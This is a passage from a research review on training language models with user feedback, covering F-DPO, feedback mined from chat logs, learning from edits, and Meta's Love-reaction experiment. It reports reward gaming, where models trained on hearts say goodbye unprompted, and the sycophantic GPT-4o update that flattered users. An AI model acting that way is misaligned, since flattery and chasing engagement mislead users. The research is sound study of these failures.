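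Partial credit is another way to get learning started. *What Broke & Why* reports that yes-or-no rewards repeatedly left models with no signal to learn from, and recommends a continuous reward wherever possible, such as the share of tests a program passes. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) similarly supports partial credit for answers that meet only some requirements. An automatic process can supply this detail in both cases, so neither is a reason to ask users for more detailed feedback.

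There is no general rule yet for when one bit of feedback is enough, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, lists this as an unanswered question. The evidence so far suggests that a simple check works when the model already succeeds some of the time, and that detailed feedback on the steps is most useful when it doesn't.

### Raters who can't tell what is right

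Many factual questions have one correct answer, but no program can check it. Feedback then comes from people, who may not know the answer.

Even school mathematics is hard to check. Raters in the GSM8K study had a reference solution and judged only solutions whose final answer was right, but they still disagreed about which ones contained major mistakes. For the model that learned from its own correct answers, at least one of two raters found a major mistake in 31.7% of solutions, while both found one in only 7.9%. For the best model, the figures were 6.8% and 0%.

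Some of this disagreement may be about what counts as a major mistake. Every rater had the reference solution, so the study can't show how much worse they would have done without it. Still, these were short problems for children, and a claim about drug interactions or tax law is harder to judge without a reference.

Raters who can't check an answer may judge it by how it sounds. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of Australia. A rater might prefer a confident sentence about Sydney, "its largest and most iconic city", to the plain and correct "Canberra". Ordinary DPO would then train the model to favor the wrong answer.

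Their remedy, F-DPO, adds one bit to each answer, recording whether it is factual or hallucinated (in other words, contains invented or false claims). If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the other is factual, the method swaps them. It also changes the penalty for every pair in which only the winner is factual:

penalty = −log σ(β(m − λ))

Here m is the gap between DPO's scores for the winner and the loser, β is the usual scaling factor, and λ is a margin like those used for graded preferences. In ordinary DPO, where λ is zero, the push towards the winner is at half strength when m is 0 and weakens as m grows. With the paper's recommended λ of 100, the push stays above half strength until m reaches 100. If both answers are factual or both are hallucinated, the original preference and the ordinary penalty still apply.

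Chaduvula and colleagues tested this on seven models, using 45,000 pairs from a public preference dataset and from answers that a language model had edited to add errors. The table shows how often each model's answers to new prompts counted as hallucinated.

| Model | Before this training | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
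| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |

Ordinary DPO increased hallucination in five of the seven models. F-DPO led to less hallucination than DPO in all seven, although Gemma-2-2B still hallucinated more than it did before training. Both parts of the method contributed. For Qwen2.5-14B, swapping the wrongly ordered pairs alone reduced the hallucination rate from 8.0% to 3.6%, using the margin alone reduced it to 3.2%, and using both reduced it to 0.8%.

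These results probably overstate the method's benefit. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training answers and graded the results, so the models may partly have learned to write answers that it rates highly. The labelling instructions also counted vague or incomplete answers as hallucinated, not just false ones. The researchers had rebalanced the data, so ordinary DPO may do less damage with a typical set of preferences. On AlpacaEval, where the models already made few errors, most of the gains disappeared, and Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0%.

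More convincing evidence comes from TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions that has an answer key. On its multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-14B scored 50.0% before preference training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. F-DPO adds a binary label for truth to the binary preference label, so this improvement didn't require a finer preference scale.

A single label for a whole answer gives imprecise feedback on mixed tasks. The summary of ibuprofen's side effects, with one dangerous sentence among several good ones, would get the same label as a summary that was false throughout. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they don't recommend the method for creative writing, where a user may well want something untrue.

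### Correct answers for different readers

Readers may want the same correct answer presented in different ways. A parent checking homework may want only "12", while the child needs to see why. Readers also differ in how much they already know, how long an explanation they will read and whether they want a list or a paragraph. Adapting to these preferences can make a model more useful, but it can also cause the model to get the answer wrong.

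Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, using multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, common sense and popular misconceptions. They took the questions each model answered correctly and asked them again with a user preference in the prompt, such as a liking for concise answers. GPT-4.1 then got 5% of these questions wrong, GPT-4o-mini 11.5% and the much smaller Mistral-7B 26%.

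The true loss of knowledge is probably smaller than measured. Some replies followed the requested style but were counted as errors because they didn't name one of the options. The measure also counts answers that changed from right to wrong but not those that changed from wrong to right.

The style preferences that led to errors varied with the type of question. When a question needed several steps of reasoning, a preference for brevity could make a model skip some of them. On short questions about misconceptions, however, Okite and colleagues found that requests for context or practical examples led to more errors than requests for clarity.

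Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *TriAlign*, found a larger effect on hard mathematics. They gave a model with 4 billion parameters invented user profiles, sometimes with an explicit description of the style each user wanted. On AIME 2025 problems, adding the description raised the share of style preferences met from 17.0% to 69.1%, but accuracy fell from 47.7% to 32.8%. Accuracy fell only from 76.7% to 75.2% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and rose from 67.2% to 73.0% on TruthfulQA.

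These experiments put preferences in the prompt rather than training the models on users' ratings. They show that pleasing a reader can conflict with getting the answer right in a single reply. Training on ratings that mix the two could build the same conflict into the model.

### Scoring correctness and presentation separately

One way to separate correctness from presentation in the mask problem is to have a program check each answer while the child and the parent rate only the presentation, out of 5.

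| Answer | Program's check | Child's rating | Parent's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| "12" | Correct | 1 | 5 |
| 12, with every step explained | Correct | 5 | 2 |
| 18, with every step explained | Wrong | 5 | 2 |

If the child gave a single overall rating and missed the mistake, the last two answers would look equally good. With separate scores, the program can reject 18 for both readers, and the choice between the other two then depends on their ratings. Fine-grained user feedback is useful on a checkable task because it can show preferences that no answer key contains, such as that the child wants steps and the parent doesn't.

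DeepSeek did something similar after R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. It added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, alongside the one for correct answers. In a test on a smaller model, this kept the language consistent, with little change in mathematics performance and a slight loss in coding. The developers could measure that loss and decide to accept it for more readable output.

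Okite and colleagues built a system that first answers the question with no knowledge of the user's preferences, then edits the answer to suit them. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, this cut the share of previously correct answers that went wrong from 5.6% to 1.1%.

The edit doesn't always work, though. When Nguyen and colleagues tried a similar two-step prompt on their smaller model, its accuracy on AIME 2025 recovered to 48.2%, but it met only 18.0% of the style preferences. They had more success training the model with TriAlign, which gives separate rewards for a correct answer and a suitable style, and subtracts a penalty when accuracy differs between groups of users. The trained model solved 46.7% of the problems and met 69.9% of the preferences. GPT-4o both wrote those preferences and judged whether the answers met them, so real users might be harder to satisfy.

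Separate scores work less well when the reader wants the explanation itself. A simpler version for the child involves new reasoning, and a check that looks only for 12 would pass it even if it included the claim that a day contains two days. A person or another program would have to check the steps again.

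## What users write back and what they edit

A user who notices a false claim in a summary of ibuprofen's side effects may reply, "It isn't safe with blood thinners," but probably won't score the summary's accuracy out of five. This written feedback identifies the error, and nobody had to request it. Chat logs contain a great many such replies. A developer can record only that the user was unhappy, or also use the reply's content (what the user wanted instead). Studies disagree about whether the content helps.

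### Finding feedback in chat logs

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) defines feedback as any part of a user's message that refers to the model's previous answer, and sorts it into five categories. One author read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million chats between the public and 25 language models, and kept the 223 that were in English and inoffensive. The table gives the number of cases in each category, with an invented example about the ibuprofen summary.

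| Category | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "I meant the side effects, not the uses." | 37 |
| Points out an error and corrects it | "No, it isn't safe with blood thinners." | 18 |
| Points out an error without correcting it | "That's wrong." | 13 |
| Asks for clarification | "Are you sure about blood thinners?" | 24 |
| Gives positive feedback | "Great, thanks!" | 9 |

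The 101 cases came from 77 conversations, about a third of those examined. Only 22 of the cases fell into the two categories of simple reply, such as "That's wrong" and "Great, thanks!", that give a developer little more information than a thumbs down or up. Feedback also seems to have become more common. A sample of 100 conversations with a 2019 chatbot contained only 11 cases, although the chatbot made at least 48 errors.

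Reading a million chats by hand is impractical, so the researchers gave the category definitions to a language model, Mixtral, and prompted it to copy out and categorize each piece of feedback. It marked 134 passages. Only 58 matched the human annotations, and it put 38 of those in the right category, but it never confused positive feedback with negative. Some of its apparent mistakes were debatable. For example, after a model explained in general terms how it worked, one user asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral treated this as a request for clarification, while the human annotator treated it as a new question.

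The detailed categories helped Mixtral find feedback. When the researchers instead asked it to mark any text that revealed the user's satisfaction and rate that satisfaction from 1 to 5, it marked 693 passages and none matched. It often marked the user's original request, which came before any answer.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* describes a better prompt, with worked examples, for detecting user feedback. The researchers labelled every user turn in 109 conversations and tested the prompt on them. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the turns that contained feedback, and 61% of the turns it flagged were correct, though newer models may do better. The researchers agreed with each other fairly well (0.70 after correcting for chance), so people can recognize this feedback even where GPT-4o-mini missed it.

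Estimates of how often users give feedback vary widely, even for the same logs. WildChat is a collection of ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free access. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort WildChat's user messages and classified 26.5% as new attempts at a request with added feedback, and 83% of those after the fifth turn. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied nine criteria for satisfaction and nine for dissatisfaction, and found signs of either in only 12.8% of WildChat's multi-turn conversations. The two classifiers evidently differ on what counts as a complaint and what counts as an ordinary follow-up.

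Praise is rare in all of these studies, and it can be a poor training signal. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found that prompts leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some users praised a model for answering a request it should have refused. In WildChat, praise also came disproportionately from creative requests (0.55 on a measure of creativity, compared with 0.24 for prompts in general). A developer who reinforced praised answers could reward harmful compliance, and would learn more about creative writing than about technical work.

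### Polarity against content

In the first training results, separating positive from negative user feedback appeared to help slightly. Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to imitate about 8,400 answers that users had praised. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 78% of the time. Training on the same number of randomly chosen chats gave 75%, so most of the gain came from seeing examples of conversation. Adding answers that users had called wrong, with KTO, raised the figure from 78% to 79%.

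*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* tested whether the content of complaints adds more. Suppose a user asks for a plot and then writes, "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" A stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, writes two new answers to the original request, one after seeing only that request and one after also seeing the first answer and the complaint. The researchers trained smaller models to imitate the new answers. A model trained on the answers informed by complaints should learn to label the axis without being asked.

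The researchers compared four training sets. The first recorded only whether users had praised or criticized each answer, and KTO used it to make praised answers more likely and criticized answers less likely. The second contained new answers to randomly chosen requests. The third and fourth contained new answers to requests whose original answers had drawn complaints, but only the fourth set's answers were written using the content of the complaint. The researchers built all four sets from each of two sources, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and used them to train two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral.

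GPT-4 graded the results on two tests. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions that average 92 tokens, while WildBench has real user requests that average 499 tokens. The two tests use different scoring scales.

| Training set | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| LMSYS: polarity only | 6.09 | 3.88 | 21.3 | −18.8 |
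| LMSYS: random requests | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS: complaints, content unused | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS: complaints, content used | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
| WildChat: polarity only | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| WildChat: random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| WildChat: complaints, content unused | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| WildChat: complaints, content used | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

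Using the content of the feedback improved MT-Bench scores by 0.15 to 0.55 points in three of the four settings and made almost no difference in the fourth. It lowered every WildBench score, by 4 to 20 points. Using only the feedback's polarity gave mixed results. KTO barely changed Vicuna's MT-Bench score and lowered its WildBench score. It improved Mistral on MT-Bench with both sources of data, but on WildBench only with the WildChat data. Choosing requests that had drawn complaints, instead of random ones, helped Vicuna but not Mistral on MT-Bench, and helped neither on WildBench. The largest gains came from imitating a stronger model, with or without feedback.

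The researchers offer two explanations for the split. One is that targeted corrections may help with easy tasks but not with hard ones. The other is that WildBench requests are already clearly specified. Training on the content of complaints teaches a model to guess wishes that the user hasn't stated, which may make it follow stated instructions less closely. If the user who wanted a wedding toast later asked to remove the joke about the former boyfriend, the training example would pair the original request with a toast without that joke. Leaving it out is a reasonable guess when the request is vague, but a mistake when the user has asked for jokes about old boyfriends.

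The experiment can't show whether difficulty or clear specification is the cause, because WildBench requests are both harder and more detailed than MT-Bench questions. Feedback should also fail on hard, vague requests if difficulty is the cause, and on easy, precise ones if clear specification is.

A reward model also compared the new answers directly. On the LMSYS data, it preferred the answer written with the complaint only 19% of the time when given just the original request, and 48% of the time when given the complaint as well. For WildChat, the figures were 9% and 44%. Taken at face value, these results mean a strong model does at least as well without the user's complaint.

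### Repairs to planted errors

In a September 2026 reply, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argue that the content of feedback is useful and that judge models fail to notice the improvement. They planted errors in good answers so that they knew exactly what a successful revision had to fix.

OpenAI's o3 model first answered 500 difficult questions, mostly about mathematics, software and logic. Another model then made four corrupted copies of each answer. One reversed a cause and its effect, one left out a crucial detail, one swapped a name or number, and one inverted a piece of logic. For example, an omission could remove the condition from a database command that deletes inactive accounts, so that it deletes every account.

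The corrupting model also wrote three short replies in the style of a hurried user. One said only that the answer was wrong, one said what was wrong, and one gave the fix. Gemini 3 Flash and the weaker Qwen3-8B then revised the corrupted answers, with or without one of these replies. The table shows how often each model repaired the error.

| Information given to the model | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
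|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

For both models, one bit of negative feedback produced about a third of the total improvement, and the content of the feedback produced the rest. On tasks like these, a failed test or a wrong final answer could often supply that bit automatically. A user who also explains the problem or gives the fix adds another 3 to 6 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and 6 to 21 for Qwen3-8B. The weaker model gains more because it finds fewer errors without help.

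The figures for the two middle rows are less certain because they come from a smaller sample of 100 questions per type of error. The paper's detailed tables also give lower rates for Gemini 3 Flash (84.9% and 90.9%, compared with 81.7% without feedback). The order is the same, but a bare complaint lowered the repair rate for reversed causes and effects from 84.8% to 79.6%.

When the test was repeated on 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations, the feedback raised the repair rate from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B. This evidence is weaker because an AI model decided whether each revision had fixed the problem, and it agreed well with human reviewers on the planted errors (0.81 after correcting for chance) but poorly on real cases (0.24). The model also had to judge each revision against the user's comment, and a comment like "That's wrong" doesn't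 give enough information to tell whether a revision is right.

### Why judge models miss repairs

The researchers then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which revision was better overall, without showing it the feedback. For the planted errors, it preferred Gemini 3 Flash's revisions made without feedback 37.8% of the time and those made with feedback 27.2% of the time, and called the rest ties. In the 205 cases where only the revision made with feedback had repaired the error, the judge chose that revision just 54.6% of the time. For Qwen3-8B's revisions, the figure was 80.8%. Where both revisions had repaired the error, the judge could fairly have preferred the one that was better written.

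The judge could generally see these errors. When it compared an original answer with a copy that differed only in the error, it chose the original at least 96.6% of the time. A revision, however, can change the whole answer. Revisions with feedback included more improvements in facts, completeness and logic, while those without it leaned more towards tone, concision and formatting. The judge therefore often had to choose between an answer that was right and one that was better presented.

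A judge model also tends to miss the same errors as the model doing the revising. In one test, Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B in which only one had repaired the error. Gemini chose the repaired revision 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error without help, but 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback to do so. Judge models are therefore least reliable when a person's correction adds the most.

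Another round of revision didn't solve the problem. The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash revise its unrepaired answers again, with or without feedback. The judge preferred the revisions made without feedback 57.3% of the time and those made with feedback 28.9% of the time.

Shi and colleagues had found something similar in 2024. GPT-4 often preferred an ordinary answer to one written to suit a user's stated wishes, until the researchers gave it those wishes as a checklist. A checklist makes the judge check for the repair, but the judge then measures whether an answer does what one user wanted, which may not make it better for anyone else.

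The planted errors are good evidence that a judge can undervalue a repair, and they cast doubt on the reward model's comparisons in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They are weaker evidence about that study's training results, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether a model can use feedback to revise an answer it has already given. Training has to improve answers to new requests, for which no feedback exists yet. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to training but didn't test this. GPT-4 graded both MT-Bench and WildBench, so a judge's preference for polished answers doesn't by itself explain why using the content of the feedback helped on one benchmark and hurt on the other.

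The planted feedback was also better than most real feedback. It usually concerned a real error, since people who checked 64 of the corrupted technical answers confirmed that 92% were wrong. Real users can be mistaken or complain about something that isn't a fault. The model that had planted the error also wrote the reply that fixed it.

Creative writing remains largely untested. The researchers also planted errors in answers to creative requests, but when people checked 32 of these answers, 13 (41%) were still acceptable. Changing a name or reversing a motive doesn't necessarily spoil a story, whereas a similar change would break a database command. The main results therefore leave creative writing out. With it included, feedback raised Gemini 3 Flash's repair rate by 19.8 points instead of 9.3. Models may find it harder to guess which detail of a story was altered, but the larger gain is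 hard to interpret because so many of the altered answers were still acceptable. For real cases, the judge chose the supposedly repaired answer only 34.0% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54.0% for Qwen3-8B. Some of the judge's apparent mistakes may instead come from the unreliable repair check.

### Training on user conversations

Several projects have trained models on the content of users' replies and reported gains. To build WildFeedback, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 find signs of dissatisfaction in WildChat and summarize what the user wanted. A model then wrote a better answer using that summary as an instruction, and the two answers formed a training pair for DPO. The GPT-4 version has 20,281 pairs. In a sample labelled by people, the most common reasons for dissatisfaction were requests for revision and factual errors, and complaints about style were less common.

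The WildFeedback paper compares its dataset with new answers to prompts from the AI-rated UltraFeedback dataset by training three models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters on each. WildFeedback did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, mostly by less than 2.5 points. This doesn't show that the users' complaints caused the improvement, because the requests in WildFeedback also came from real conversations, and the paper didn't test the same requests with new answers written without the feedback.

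Jin and colleagues compared two ways of training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In one, the model rewrote its own answers using the user's feedback. In the other, it wrote new answers without seeing the feedback or its first answer. In both cases, they then trained it with DPO to prefer the new answers. They tested the results on two standard benchmarks and on conversations from 100 WildChat users. For the WildChat conversations, OpenAI's o3 read each user's earlier chats and judged which of two answers that person would prefer.

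| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Users' own conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 | 21.3 | 32.5 |
| New answers written without feedback | 34.7 | 50.0 | 46.3 |
| Rewrites with the user's feedback | 35.2 | 51.2 | 52.0 |

As in the earlier experiment on comments about Reddit summaries, most of the improvement came from making a second attempt. The users' feedback added about one point on the standard tests and 5.7 points on users' own conversations. This difference makes sense if much of the feedback concerns what particular people want, because AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard don't measure whether an answer suits a particular user. The difference may also reflect the judge, which had more information about what a good answer would be for each user.

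Unlike in the WildBench results, using the content didn't hurt here. This may be because training with DPO used both the rejected answer and the better one, whereas the earlier study only trained models to imitate the new answers. Heavy filtering may also explain the difference. Jin and colleagues discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original, which raised the gain from training on users' feedback from 2.5 to 23.4 points on users' conversations and from 3.3 to 17.7 on standard tests. But if reward models share the judges' weakness, the filter may also discard some real repairs.

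The same team also tested reasoning, using simulated feedback. They took 10,000 wrong solutions from the step-by-step mathematics labels that OpenAI had collected, and simulated a user who said things like "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error" without giving the answer. Training on the model's rewrites raised average accuracy on four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge from 26.5% to 31.8%. They didn't train a version on new solutions written without the feedback, so a second attempt may again explain part of the gain. The feedback was also less realistic, because the simulated users knew from expert labels where the mistake was, which a pupil using a chatbot for homework often wouldn't.

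A different approach avoids rewriting altogether. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, let the model work out which words of its answer a reply applies to. The model calculates the probability of each word in its original answer twice, before and after seeing the user's next message. The training signal for word i is

Aᵢ = log P(wordᵢ after seeing the reply) − log P(wordᵢ before seeing it)

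In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer on whether water is wet, the model writes "YES, water is wet", and the user complains about the extra words. If the comma's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.1 once the complaint is added to the model's context, its signal is log(0.1/0.6), or −1.79, so training makes the comma less likely. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.5 to 0.6, its signal is +0.18. The complaint therefore works like span feedback, although nobody marked a span. When the next message is unrelated to the answer, the probabilities barely change and the model learns almost nothing from it.

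The team trained four models on about 14,000 conversations that Shi and colleagues had selected for feedback. They also trained one of the four on a random sample of WildChat. The table shows the change in score on each test, in percentage points. IFEval measures how well a model follows explicit instructions.

| Model | Open-ended chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Instructions (IFEval) | Mathematics and code (Arena-Hard) | Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) |
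|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +8.2 | +1.3 | −1.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | +2.6 | +1.1 | +1.5 | +2.5 | +0.8 |
| Olmo3-7B, before preference training | +0.9 | +0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Olmo3-7B, after preference training | +1.4 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.8 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, random conversations | +1.4 | +0.6 | −0.6 | +0.3 | −0.1 |

Scores on open-ended chat improved in every case, while scores on mathematics and code rose slightly for two models and fell in two of the five runs. Many of the changes are small enough to be due to chance, but the pattern fits the expectation that users' replies are more useful where a good answer depends on what the user wants. The models weren't simply learning from the logged answers, which came from older versions of ChatGPT. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate those answers lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score from 37.9 to 18.9. But the study didn't test a version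 trained only on whether each reply was positive or negative, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from what the replies said.

### Corrections for everyone and wishes for one person

A user's comment that "Ibuprofen isn't safe with blood thinners" would improve a summary for every reader, while "Cut the joke, his name still upsets her" improves a toast for one family. A developer who trains a single model on both comments is treating the second user's personal wish as a general rule.

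Some feedback applies only to the user who gave it. In the real cases that Don-Yehiya and colleagues collected, one user asked for a pasta recipe and then said that it should be vegan. Applying that correction to everyone would make every pasta recipe vegan. The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash classify feedback as general if it should change the answer for anyone asking the same question. Feedback about factual errors, logical flaws, safety problems and missing essentials counted as general, while requests such as "make it shorter" counted as personal. The model classified 47.9% of cases as general, and a human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of 165 classifications.

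So about half of the feedback in these logs may be unsuitable for training a model that serves everyone. That feedback is still useful, but a developer has to link it to the person who gave it. It is likely to be more common in tasks like writing a toast than in calculations, where a correction holds for everyone. The study doesn't break the 47.9% down by task, so it can't confirm this.

Users' preferences differ most on length. Jin and colleagues had a language model infer the habits of 5,000 WildChat users from their chats. Half preferred full, informative answers and 36% preferred concise ones, so training on every "make it shorter" would make answers worse for many people. Users agreed much more on tone, with 85% preferring serious, professional answers and 5% casual ones. The researchers also trained a model on users' feedback, giving it a short description of each user. When the model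 also had a description at test time, it won 62.5% of comparisons on how well answers suited the user, up from 54.6% without one, but it followed instructions slightly less well.

The word-by-word method can also adapt a model to one person. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this on summaries with a simulated user who liked concise, casual and simple writing. The adapted model's summaries beat the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges and more than 95% after 200. When the simulated user switched to the opposite tastes, the model adapted to them. A real user is less consistent and may not comment on 50 summaries. The same language model played the user and judged the results, so one interpretation of "casual" could have shaped both the feedback and the scores.

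### Learning from edits

Some users fix an answer themselves instead of replying. If someone deletes a joke from a toast, the edit shows where the problem was and gives an acceptable version, but it doesn't show why the user made the change. The user might dislike jokes, or only that one. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) developed CIPHER, a method meant to infer the reason.

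After each substantial edit, CIPHER prompts a language model to describe the preference that would explain it, such as "bullet points, brief", and stores the description with the document. When a similar document arrives, CIPHER retrieves the descriptions from the closest past cases, combines them, and adds the result to the prompt. The model doesn't change, so one person's taste can't affect what everyone else gets, and the user can read and correct the stored descriptions.

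CIPHER was tested over 200 rounds each of summarizing documents and writing emails. GPT-4 played a user whose hidden preferences depended on the type of document, for example bullet points for Wikipedia pages and a question-and-answer format for film reviews. The score was the number of tokens this user inserted, deleted or replaced, so a lower score means less work for the user.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
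|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One general preference, learned from early edits | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| Similar past edits shown to the model | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER, best version for each task | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| True preference given to the model | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by about 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Learning a single preference for all documents made summaries worse than learning nothing, because one person can want different styles for different types of document. Showing the model past edits without an explanation helped with summaries but not with emails, which suggests that the inferred reason for an edit was more useful than the edit itself.

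These edits were almost entirely about style, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would learn from factual corrections. The method also needs a reliable editor. GPT-4 checked every text against a fixed preference and revised any that didn't match it, whereas a busy person may fix only the worst sentence. Results were more modest in a small test where three people edited summaries to fit a preference the researchers had assigned. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those from a model that knew the preference, and made about twice as many changes to CIPHER's overall.

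## Ratings collected in deployed products

A chatbot with millions of users can collect a huge number of binary ratings without paying anyone to read an answer. Real users rate only the answers they choose to, so experiments with hired raters and simulated users are a poor guide to how useful these ratings are. Results from deployed products suggest that binary ratings are enough to predict and increase users' approval, but also that approval can rise while answers get worse.

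### Training on Love reactions

Users of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, can press and hold a message to give it a heart, called a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models to get more of these reactions.

Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, so collecting 100,000 hearts takes around 100 million messages. Hearts were chosen over thumbs partly because they were more closely linked to whether new users came back. When a new user's rate of giving hearts was 10 percentage points higher, their odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs up. These correlations may not be causal, since someone who already enjoys the chatbot may both give more hearts and return more often.

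The training data contained a million messages, of which 100,000 had hearts. The rest counted as negative examples, although most users who don't leave a heart haven't expressed an opinion. A reward model with 8 billion parameters learned to predict the probability of a heart from the message and up to ten turns of conversation. It scored a message with a heart higher than one without 85% of the time. Some of this accuracy may come from the conversation rather than the message, because users often leave hearts when saying a friendly goodbye.

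A pairwise comparison avoids this problem, since both answers respond to the same prompt. To see how much the lack of pairs matters, Han and colleagues took a public dataset of comparisons, kept one random answer from each pair, and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on the pairs, and the gap became marginal above 100,000 examples. A large product may therefore lose little by collecting binary ratings instead of comparisons. But people had judged every answer in this dataset, so the test didn't account for users who don't leave ratings.

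The reward model was very good at comparing versions of the chatbot. The researchers took ten past versions, none trained to earn Love reactions, and averaged the model's scores for each version's answers to the same 10,000 prompts. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in Love reactions when real users tried those versions. Ten versions is a small sample, but averaging over thousands of answers removes much of the noise, so a reward model that often misjudges a single message can still rank versions well.

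The researchers then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama with separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted Love. All three versions weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, but they weighted Love at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test, randomly assigned users sent each version at least a million prompts.

| Measure | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
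| Predicted Love score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Hearts per million messages | About 1,000 | About 1,097 | About 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The higher weight increased hearts by 28%, and the lower weight increased them by 9.7%. The 95% interval for the smaller increase is about 1% to 19%, which is probably too narrow because the calculation treats prompts as independent, even though one person can send many.

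Only differences between scores are meaningful in the Bradley–Terry model, so the helpfulness losses of 4% and 16% that Han and colleagues report can't be interpreted as percentages. In that model, a fall of 0.25 means the original version's answer would win about 56% of comparisons, and a fall of 0.07 means it would win about 52%. This loss is moderate, but it affects the average answer, while the extra hearts went to fewer than one message in 3,000.

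Both models trained on Love also learned to say "bye" more often, because messages containing it were twice as likely as others to receive a heart in the training data. They asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the one with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who hadn't tried to leave. A heart at the end of a conversation may be thanks for advice given five messages earlier, but the training data attached it to the farewell. This is the credit assignment problem again, spread over a conversation instead of a single answer. A reason as short as "good advice" would have helped to show what the heart was for.

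Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. Answers became more cheerful, but their length almost didn't change. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. Training on hearts could therefore help a model write a warmer wedding toast, but it could also reward a friendly summary of ibuprofen's side effects that contains a dangerous mistake.

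### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into a similar problem with thumbs ratings. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

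OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users. OpenAI considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. Other changes involved more recent data and ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so it probably made the shift worse.

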